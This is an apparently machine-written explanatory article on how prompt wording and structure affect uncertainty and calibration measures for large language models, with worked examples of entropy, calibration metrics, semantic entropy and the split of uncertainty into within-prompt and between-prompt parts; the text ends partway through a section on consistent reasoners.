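# How Prompt Structure Affects Uncertainty Estimates in Large Language Models

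## What a language model's uncertainty is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and the question. Researchers treat the probabilities, or numbers they derive from them, as measures of the model's uncertainty, and people use those measures to decide how far to trust an answer.

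The probabilities depend on the whole prompt, not only on the question. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland and might type "What is the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland". The same model can assign different probabilities after each prompt so, strictly speaking, its uncertainty is for a given prompt rather than for the question itself.

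### From prompt to answer

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. Before token i appears, the model outputs

p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the prompt and the answer so far. The decoding procedure draws a token from this distribution and appends it, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is the product of the steps:

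p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the reply starts with "Edinburgh" with probability 0.6 and with "It" with probability 0.3. After "It", the next token is "is" with probability 0.9, and the one after that is "Edinburgh" with probability 0.95. Leaving aside the token that ends the reply, the one-word answer has probability 0.6 and "It is Edinburgh" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.26. The two answers mean the same thing, so the probability that the model names Edinburgh is at least their sum, about 0.86, rather than the probability of either answer alone.

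Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before a token is drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. With two candidate tokens at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 gives 75% and 25%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model, so a spread of answers measured at 0.5 is not comparable with one measured at 1.

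Users can no longer change the temperature on some recent commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Any non-default value already returned an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Outside researchers cannot repeat temperature experiments on these models.

### The parts of a prompt

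*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, names the usual components of a prompt: a directive (the instruction or question), examples, output format, style instructions, a role for the model, and additional information. The survey discourages calling the additional information "context" because that word already has too many other uses.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System message | You answer geography questions for a school quiz. |
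| Instruction | Reply with the name of one city and nothing else. |
| Example | Capital of Wales: Cardiff |
| Document | The Scottish Parliament sits in Edinburgh. |
| Question | Capital of Scotland: |

Deleting the document, swapping the Welsh example for a Swiss one, or moving the instruction to the end changes x without changing the question.

A chat model also needs a chat template, the fixed pattern that turns separate messages into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how the template inserts control tokens to mark which text comes from the system message, the user or the assistant (the model's side of the chat), and usually where the reply should begin. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but they use different markers, and their performance drops drastically with the wrong ones. The control tokens are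 part of x, even though users of a chat window never see them.

### Spread, confidence and correctness

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible answers. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

with the sum running over the answers. If a model gives one answer 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. At 50/50 it is exactly 1 bit, four equally likely answers make 2 bits, and a single certain answer makes 0. The result depends on what counts as one answer. Treat "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" as different strings and the entropy goes up; group answers by meaning first and the result is semantic entropy.

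Papers use the words "uncertainty" and "confidence" loosely, often treating one as simply the opposite of the other. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a useful distinction between uncertainty, which is a property of the whole distribution of answers, and confidence, which is a property of one particular answer. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) sorts the field's measures in the same way, separating the probability of a response from entropy and other measures of variation. Uncertainty can change while confidence in the top answer stays the same. If a model gives its top answer 50% and a single other answer the remaining 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If ten other answers get 5% each instead, the entropy is about 2.7 bits, but confidence in the top answer is still 50%.

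Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies self-consistent errors. For each question a model got wrong, the researchers sampled fifteen more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original wrong answer. The measured spread across these answers is zero, although all of them are wrong.

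When a model is sampled repeatedly on the same problem, it can often give the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from several open models. For Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem matched 49% of the time. Althoubi also cites measurements by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough because members of a graduate course submitted the runs without logging the exact model version.

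A model can also spread its probability over many answers that are all correct. For example, a prompt that asks for any city in Scotland should produce high entropy and no mistakes.

### Scoring a confidence score

Relating a model's confidence to its correctness requires many answers that someone has checked. A confidence score is calibrated if, among the answers that get confidence p, a fraction p are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers. For example, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the score which answers are wrong.

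Ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, are enough to show how the standard measures work. Three different scores rate the same ten.

| Answer | Right? | Graded score | Constant score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
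| 7 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 9 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. For the graded score, 80% of the five answers at 0.9 are right (a gap of 0.1), and 40% of the five at 0.6 are right (a gap of 0.2). Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

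The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The graded score's squared differences add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25 over ten answers, so its Brier score is 0.225.

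AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under the graded score, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

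| Measure | Graded score | Constant score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) gives a similar warning about ECE: a model that reports its average accuracy for every question can look well calibrated. The Brier score is less misleading because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise it on average. Still, the Brier scores of the graded and constant scores differ by only 0.015 here, so a Brier score alone can hide how little a confidence score discriminates.

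The inflated score has the opposite fault. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one but gives 85% confidence to answers that are all wrong. AUROC does not reflect this overconfidence because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, it depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same under any rescaling that keeps that order. ECE's weakness is that it depends on how the scores are binned. The 0.37 in the table assumes ten bins of equal width. With five wider bins, all ten answers fall into the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.31.

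*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A score fixed at 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A score based only on the difficulty of each question, and not on the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A score can therefore do well on all three measures by reflecting how hard the questions are, even if it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

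### Deciding which answers to check

Researchers disagree about which measure matters most. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that the confidence scores models state are often on the wrong scale and that agreement among a few samples is a coarse measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not test whether confidence scores match how often the model is correct.

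How useful a confidence score is depends largely on what the user does with it. Suppose a reviewer has time to check four of the ten answers above and picks the four with the lowest confidence. Only the ranking of the answers matters for this task. With the inflated score, the reviewer finds all four errors. With the graded score, the reviewer finds 2.4 on average, and with the constant score 1.6, which is no better than picking at random.

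If the reviewer can instead check any number of answers, and a missed error is as bad as four checks, then checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 25%, or confidence is below 0.75. Using this fixed threshold requires confidence to match the probability of being correct. The inflated score lets all ten answers through, including four false ones, for a loss equal to 16 checks. The constant score sends all ten for review, for a loss of 10. The graded score sends five and misses one error, for a loss of 9.

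Automated systems use thresholds to route answers by stated confidence, the figure a model generates when asked how sure it is. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that a confidently wrong answer therefore passes through the filters meant to catch it. People similarly act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

Prompt structure matters here because a threshold set with one prompt may not suit another. Xia and colleagues observe that a well-calibrated method can still produce confidence values that fluctuate under minor changes to the prompt. If a team sets its threshold at 0.75 and then rewrites the instructions, the same threshold may let through a different share of errors.

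### Base and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. A base model asked for the capital of Scotland may answer, or it may continue with more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then train the model further on conversations and instructions to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. Some of this training has the model imitate sample replies (supervised fine-tuning), and some rewards replies that people or automatic checks prefer.

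Instruction tuning tends to make models more useful but their token probabilities less well calibrated. In an early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pre-trained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but matched it significantly less well after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Tuning raised accuracy but worsened both ECE and the Brier score in all six. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it made Qwen3-8B more accurate but also more overconfident.

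Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models start out well calibrated. If a base model puts 70% on its favoured answer to each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting a little probability away from those answers would improve its predictions. Next-token training should already have made such an easy improvement. Training that rewards preferred replies does not push the model to make it. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no easy improvement of this kind remains. They assumed, plausibly, that ordinary training reaches that state.

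Their experiments fit the theory. Across more than 650 evaluations of open models with up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when the prompt asked for a direct answer, and many of the instruction-tuned ones were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. The theory predicts this because supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of objective as pre-training.

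It is harder to tell whether the newest commercial models share the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety results in each, but no calibration figures in any.

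## Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities and sampled answers

Measuring a model's calibration requires turning its output into a confidence or uncertainty score. Some methods use the token probabilities, some compare repeated answers, and some ask the model how sure it is. The prompt affects these methods at different points, so the same edit can change one score a lot and another hardly at all.

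### Scores from a single answer

The most direct score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Every term depends on the prompt x, and so does the number of terms. An extra token can never raise the total. In the earlier example, "Edinburgh" had a probability of 0.6 and "It is Edinburgh" about 0.26. A prompt that draws out longer answers therefore tends to lower this score, even if the model still favours the same city.

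The usual repair is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, n:

c(y | x) = exp[(1/n) log p(y | x)] = p(y | x)^(1/n).

The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this mean as the token confidence of 80 models. It reverses the order of the two answers above, with "It is Edinburgh" scoring 0.64 and the single word 0.60.

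Length normalisation also introduces a bias. Suppose a model names a city in a ten-token sentence, giving the city token a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. The length-normalised score is 0.92. If the prompt asks for the city alone, the score is 0.5, although the model is just as unsure about the city. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this normalisation assumes expected uncertainty does not depend on length. They think this is roughly true for some tasks but less so for trivia, where the reference answers are short and a long reply may well be less certain.

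The choice of prompt and score may reverse a study's conclusion. Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved the calibration of Qwen3 models, contrary to the studies of instruction tuning in the previous section. They prompted the models for brief reasoning, an answer and a statement of uncertainty, and averaged token confidence over the generated response, whereas the base models that did well in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments only had to answer directly.

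### Lettered options and P(True)

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of length. The prompt lists the options with letters, and the researcher reads off the probability of each letter at the start of the answer. It is common to rescale these so that they add up to 1:

q(k | x) = p(k | x) / Σⱼ p(j | x),

where j runs over the letters on offer. Say the model puts 0.45 on B, 0.15 on A, 0.05 on C and the other 0.35 on words like "The" that would begin a sentence. After rescaling, B has 0.69. An instruction to reply with one letter might remove most of that 0.35, which would raise the raw probability of B while leaving the rescaled one about where it was.

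In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of score on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, provided the prompt showed the lettered options before the model had to choose. Without the list, probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

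Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and adding solved examples to the prompt did not fix this.

For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues proposed a score called P(True), which takes two prompts. The first is the ordinary question x, and the model's reply to it is an answer a. The second prompt, x′, repeats the question, presents a as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the first option:

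P(True) = p("(A)" | x′).

Rewording x, the prompt that produces the answer, affects the score through that answer, while rewording x′, the prompt that asks whether the answer is true, affects it directly. With no solved examples in x′, P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, clearly for short answers and less for code and mathematical word problems.

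### Entropy of repeated samples

Another approach ignores the token probabilities and runs the same prompt many times. If nₐ of M sampled answers are a, the estimated entropy is

Ĥ(x) = −Σₐ (nₐ/M) log₂(nₐ/M).

The prompt, including the system message and any examples, stays fixed, and only the random draws differ. The score therefore applies to the question as asked in that prompt, and every sampled answer gets the same score.

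Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Three replies read "Canberra", three "It is Canberra", three "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". Counted as strings, the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 3 × 0.521 + 0.332, or 1.90 bits. But the first two strings mean the same thing. Counted by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, or 1.30 bits. The 0.60-bit difference is uncertainty about phrasing. The answers that name Canberra split evenly between two phrasings, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and they make up 0.6 of the sample, so they contribute 0.6 × 1 bit.

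The second figure is the semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. Write C for a group of answers with one meaning. Its probability is the sum over every string s in the group, and the entropy runs over groups:

p(C | x) = Σ p(s | x) for s in C,

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) log₂ p(C | x).

(Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

To form the groups, Kuhn and colleagues gave pairs of answers to a small language model trained to detect entailment, meaning that one statement follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. "Canberra" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, so the entailment model also needs the question as input. The question is therefore used both to generate the answers and to group them.

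*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of semantic entropy. The discrete version uses each group's share of the sampled answers, as in the Canberra example. The other adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals. The rescaling is necessary because length-normalised scores are not true probabilities, and those of the two Edinburgh answers add up to 1.24. If the only other sampled answer is "Glasgow" at 0.1, the rescaled shares are 0.93 and 0.07, and the semantic entropy is 0.38 bits. With the raw sequence probabilities it would be 0.48 bits, so two papers can report semantic entropies that differ by 0.1 bits for the same samples.

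Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The discrete version did about as well as the weighted one. The researchers left out the reference passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The results therefore apply to answering from memory and may not carry over to prompts that include a source document.

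Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, applied the counting formula to newer commercial models. They drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made so few mistakes.

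Two of their results need some care. They found that plain entropy did as well as semantic entropy, but they grouped answers for semantic entropy by exact match after tidying the format, so the two calculations were nearly identical. They also got an AUROC of 0.96 on tasks such as writing a sentence without digits, but for those tasks their software recorded only whether each reply obeyed the rule, which also determined whether the reply was correct. The figures for multiple-choice questions (0.66) and school mathematics (0.68) are a better guide.

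### Asking the model

The last method is to ask. The prompt requests a number, and software extracts it from the reply. In symbols, the stated confidence is a draw from

p(c | x⁺, a),

where x⁺ is the original prompt plus the request and a is the answer. The request is part of the prompt, so it can change the answer as well as the confidence. And because the model generates the number like any other text, a run that produces "80%" may be followed by one that produces "90%" for the same answer.

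Models can also state their confidence in words. Tao and colleagues asked models to express doubt through phrases like "probably" and had a second model convert the phrases to numbers. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, this method had better ECE and AUROC than either numerical confidence or token confidence. Some of this success was accidental, because small models often failed to follow the required format, and the second model tended to rate those replies as very uncertain when many of them happened to be wrong.

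### When a provider hides the probabilities

Sampled entropy, discrete semantic entropy and stated confidence need only the text of the replies. A researcher can also approximate option probabilities and P(True) by sampling the answer letter many times and counting how often each letter appears, although this recovers the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. Counting doesn't work for the likelihood of a long answer, because the exact string may never appear twice. On models that lock the temperature, such as the recent Claude models mentioned earlier, a researcher can still sample repeatedly, but only at the provider's setting.

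OpenAI's documentation for its Responses API, an interface through which other software calls its models, lists the log-probabilities of output tokens as an optional extra. In practice it depends on the model and the settings. Posts on the company's user forum are the best evidence for the GPT-5 series:

- A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* notes that log-probabilities have been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview.
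- The error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, from early 2026, likewise rules them out for reasoning models.
- The user behind *GPT-5.1/5.2* did get them from those two models in January 2026 by setting the reasoning effort to "none". The list came back empty as soon as the request also forced the reply into a fixed data format.

That last case is a problem for anyone studying prompts, because changing the output format removed the measurement. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin was told that Google's Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. That exchange dates from the time of Gemini 2.0 and does not cover Google's own interface.

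### Too few samples

Entropy computed from a few samples is too low on average. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the true entropy is 1 bit. Two samples will match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The average rises to 0.83 bits with five samples and 0.92 with ten.

*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the size of the shortfall for large samples as roughly

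(r − 1) / (2n) nats,

where r is the number of possible answers and n the number of samples. The r in this formula matters for comparing prompts. An open-ended prompt allows more answers than a narrow one, so its entropy falls further short, and a comparison based on ten samples each will tend to understate the difference between them.

Entropy estimates from small samples are also coarse. Five answers can be grouped in only seven ways, with entropy ranging from 0 bits when all are the same to 2.32 bits when all are different, and no possible values between 0 and 0.72. A prompt edit that slightly shifts the underlying probabilities will usually leave the estimate unchanged, but will sometimes make it jump.

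Part of the shortfall comes from answers that the model could give but happened not to. Ecologists have the same problem with species they did not catch, and their methods carry over. If f₁ answers appeared exactly once among n samples, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen answers is f₁/n. In the Canberra sample only "Melbourne" appeared once, so the estimate is 0.1. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks the observed shares p̂ accordingly and then gives extra weight to the answers that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

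p̃ = (1 − f₁/n) p̂,

Ĥ = −Σ p̃ log₂ p̃ / [1 − (1 − p̃)ⁿ].

The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.53 bits.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy estimates from ten samples with a reference value from a hundred, using five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The usual discrete semantic entropy estimate was too low on average. Their corrected estimator, which is similar to Chao–Shen, came closer to the reference in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. The gain was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, where the correction cut the mean squared error by half or more for every model. These figures are approximate because the reference is itself an estimate.

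No correction solves the problem completely. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that estimators with less bias can vary more from one set of samples to the next. The Chao–Shen estimator also fails when every sampled answer is different, because it then estimates the probability of unseen answers as 100%. McCabe and Huang's method avoids this failure and had consistently low error in simulations with ten samples. A study that compares prompts should at least use the same number of samples for each.

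### Wrong groups

Grouping mistakes can raise or lower semantic entropy. In the Canberra example, failing to merge two phrasings of the right answer raises it, and merging two different wrong answers lowers it.

| How the ten answers are grouped | Shares | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, by meaning | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 |
| "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" kept apart | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.90 |
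| "Sydney" and "Melbourne" merged | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.97 |

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their automatic grouping was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. Many of the remaining cases are probably judgement calls. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a probable fabrication, although the answers agreed on the year.

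If the prompt had asked for only the year, that split could not have happened. A format instruction can therefore lower the measured semantic entropy just by making answers easier to group. Researchers need to check how the answers were grouped before concluding that a more detailed prompt made a model more certain.

### Within one prompt and between prompts

Each score so far measures uncertainty under a single prompt. To find out how much uncertainty comes from the choice of prompt, a researcher has to run several versions of the prompt and compare the distributions of answers.

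Number the versions 1 to K and give each a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. Version k gives answer a with probability pₖ(a). Someone who picks a version at random according to the weights and then samples an answer is drawing from the pooled distribution

p̄(a) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(a).

The total entropy is H(p̄) = −Σₐ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a). Substituting the definition of p̄ for its first appearance gives

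H(p̄) = −Σₖ wₖ Σₐ pₖ(a) log₂ p̄(a).

Now write log₂ p̄(a) as log₂ pₖ(a) − log₂ [pₖ(a)/p̄(a)]. The sum separates into two parts:

H(p̄) = Σₖ wₖ H(pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ Σₐ pₖ(a) log₂ [pₖ(a)/p̄(a)].

The first part is the within-prompt uncertainty, the average entropy when the prompt version is held fixed. The second is the between-prompt uncertainty, the average distance of each version's distribution from the pooled one. This between-prompt uncertainty is never negative, and it is zero only if every version gives the same distribution. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the prompt version, which is the average number of bits by which uncertainty falls when one learns which version the model received.

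Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two equally weighted wordings of the prompt give the first answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average probability is 0.7, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropies for the separate wordings are 0.47 bits and 1 bit, which average 0.73 bits. The remaining 0.15 bits come from the difference between the probabilities the two wordings give.

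Variance splits in the same way. Score the first answer as 1 and the second as 0. A version with probability pₖ has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ (pₖ − p̄)².

| | Entropy in bits | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Within prompts | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Between prompts | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The between-prompt share is 17% by entropy and 19% by variance, so the two measures need not agree exactly. Variance can also account for partial similarity between answers if software first turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

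Splitting total entropy into between-prompt and within-prompt parts shows how much of the uncertainty comes from wording, which repeated sampling from one prompt cannot show. Suppose a question has two equally weighted wordings and two possible answers. If one wording always produces the first answer and the other always produces the second, the entropy for each wording is zero, and a user who tried only one would get the same answer every time. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it between prompts. If both wordings instead produce each answer with probability 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but it is all within prompts, and trying the other wording would reveal nothing new.

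The result depends on which prompt wordings are compared and how much weight each gets. The comparison also requires one set of answer groups shared by all wordings. If the software sorts the answers to each wording separately, it may label the same meaning differently and create a false difference between wordings.

Small samples make the split overstate sensitivity to wording. Suppose two wordings each produce the same two answers with equal probability, and we draw five samples from each. The within-prompt estimate averages 0.83 bits, as above, while the pooled estimate, which uses all ten samples, averages 0.92. The 0.09-bit difference looks like sensitivity to wording, although the wordings behave identically. With only one sample per wording, the within-prompt estimate is always zero, so the method attributes all the spread to the prompt.

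### Why "epistemic" and "aleatoric" cause confusion

The entropy split was applied to groups of models before it was applied to prompts. In that earlier work, the versions are different sets of model parameters and the input stays the same. Researchers there usually call the within-model part aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance and more knowledge would not remove it. They call the disagreement between models epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. Papers on prompts have borrowed the formula and the labels, but do not attach the labels to the same parts.

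Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, add different clarifications to a question. To "Who is the president of this country?" they might add that the country is the United States. If different clarifications lead to different answers, the question was ambiguous. They treat ambiguity as a property of the data, so they call the between-prompt part of the uncertainty aleatoric and the within-prompt part epistemic, though they admit that the second label departs from the usual definition. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, instead use paraphrases, which are meant to keep the question's meaning the same. They reverse the labels, calling the between-prompt part epistemic and the within-prompt part aleatoric.

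Papers also disagree about whether uncertainty from in-context examples is aleatoric or epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) links aleatoric uncertainty to the examples and epistemic uncertainty to the model's parameters and settings. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) classifies uncertainty due to a lack of in-context data as epistemic. Papers disagree even about the entropy of answers to a single fixed prompt. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as aleatoric, while Arana and colleagues take inconsistent answers to a repeated prompt as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

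Some of this disagreement is justified because the two studies vary the prompt differently. One adds clarifications, which supply new information, so a large between-prompt part means the question was unclear. The other uses paraphrases, which should not add information, so a large between-prompt part means the model is unstable. Both studies use the same formula, so its result alone doesn't show which interpretation applies.

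*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that Hou and colleagues contradict themselves by calling uncertainty aleatoric, which means irreducible, and then proposing to reduce it by asking the user for clarification. The paper makes a similar objection to the labels in the study of in-context examples. It proposes calling uncertainty epistemic if a stated experiment, such as trying other examples or asking a question, can reduce it, so the label depends on which experiments are available.

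Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual-information term and also define it as the part that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the measure and the definition can conflict. In its example, a hidden coin flip decides every label in region B and has no effect on region A, where labels are pure noise. All the training data come from region A. For a question about region B, the uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it mutual information with the hidden coin. More data from region A would not reduce this uncertainty, but one observation from region B would remove it entirely. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what kind of data one can collect.

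Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also give conflicting results before anyone collects more data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no problem down to two explanations, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that researchers want to distinguish many concepts, while the traditional scheme has only two categories.

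Researchers still use the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" partly because they help in choosing a remedy. Hou and colleagues recommend giving the model more knowledge when the epistemic part is large and making the question more specific when the aleatoric part is large. That advice is sensible when the prompt versions are clarifications, but it would be wrong for paraphrases, where a large between-prompt part is no evidence that the question was vague. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction and ask researchers to state which parts of the process they held fixed and which they varied. The names "within-prompt" and "between-prompt" show whether the prompt was fixed or varied, and later sections use them whatever label a paper chose.

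## How uncertainty should respond when a prompt changes

Splitting uncertainty into within-prompt and between-prompt parts shows how much a model's answers depend on the prompt, but not which prompt changes should affect its probabilities. To determine that, researchers compare the model with a consistent reasoner, an idealised agent whose probabilities obey probability theory and who updates on evidence using Bayes' rule. This rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The comparison is fair only if the prompts satisfy certain assumptions, which real prompts often violate.

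### Rewording a question

If two prompts x and x′ ask the same question, a consistent reasoner gives every answer a the same probability after both:

p(a | x) = p(a | x′).

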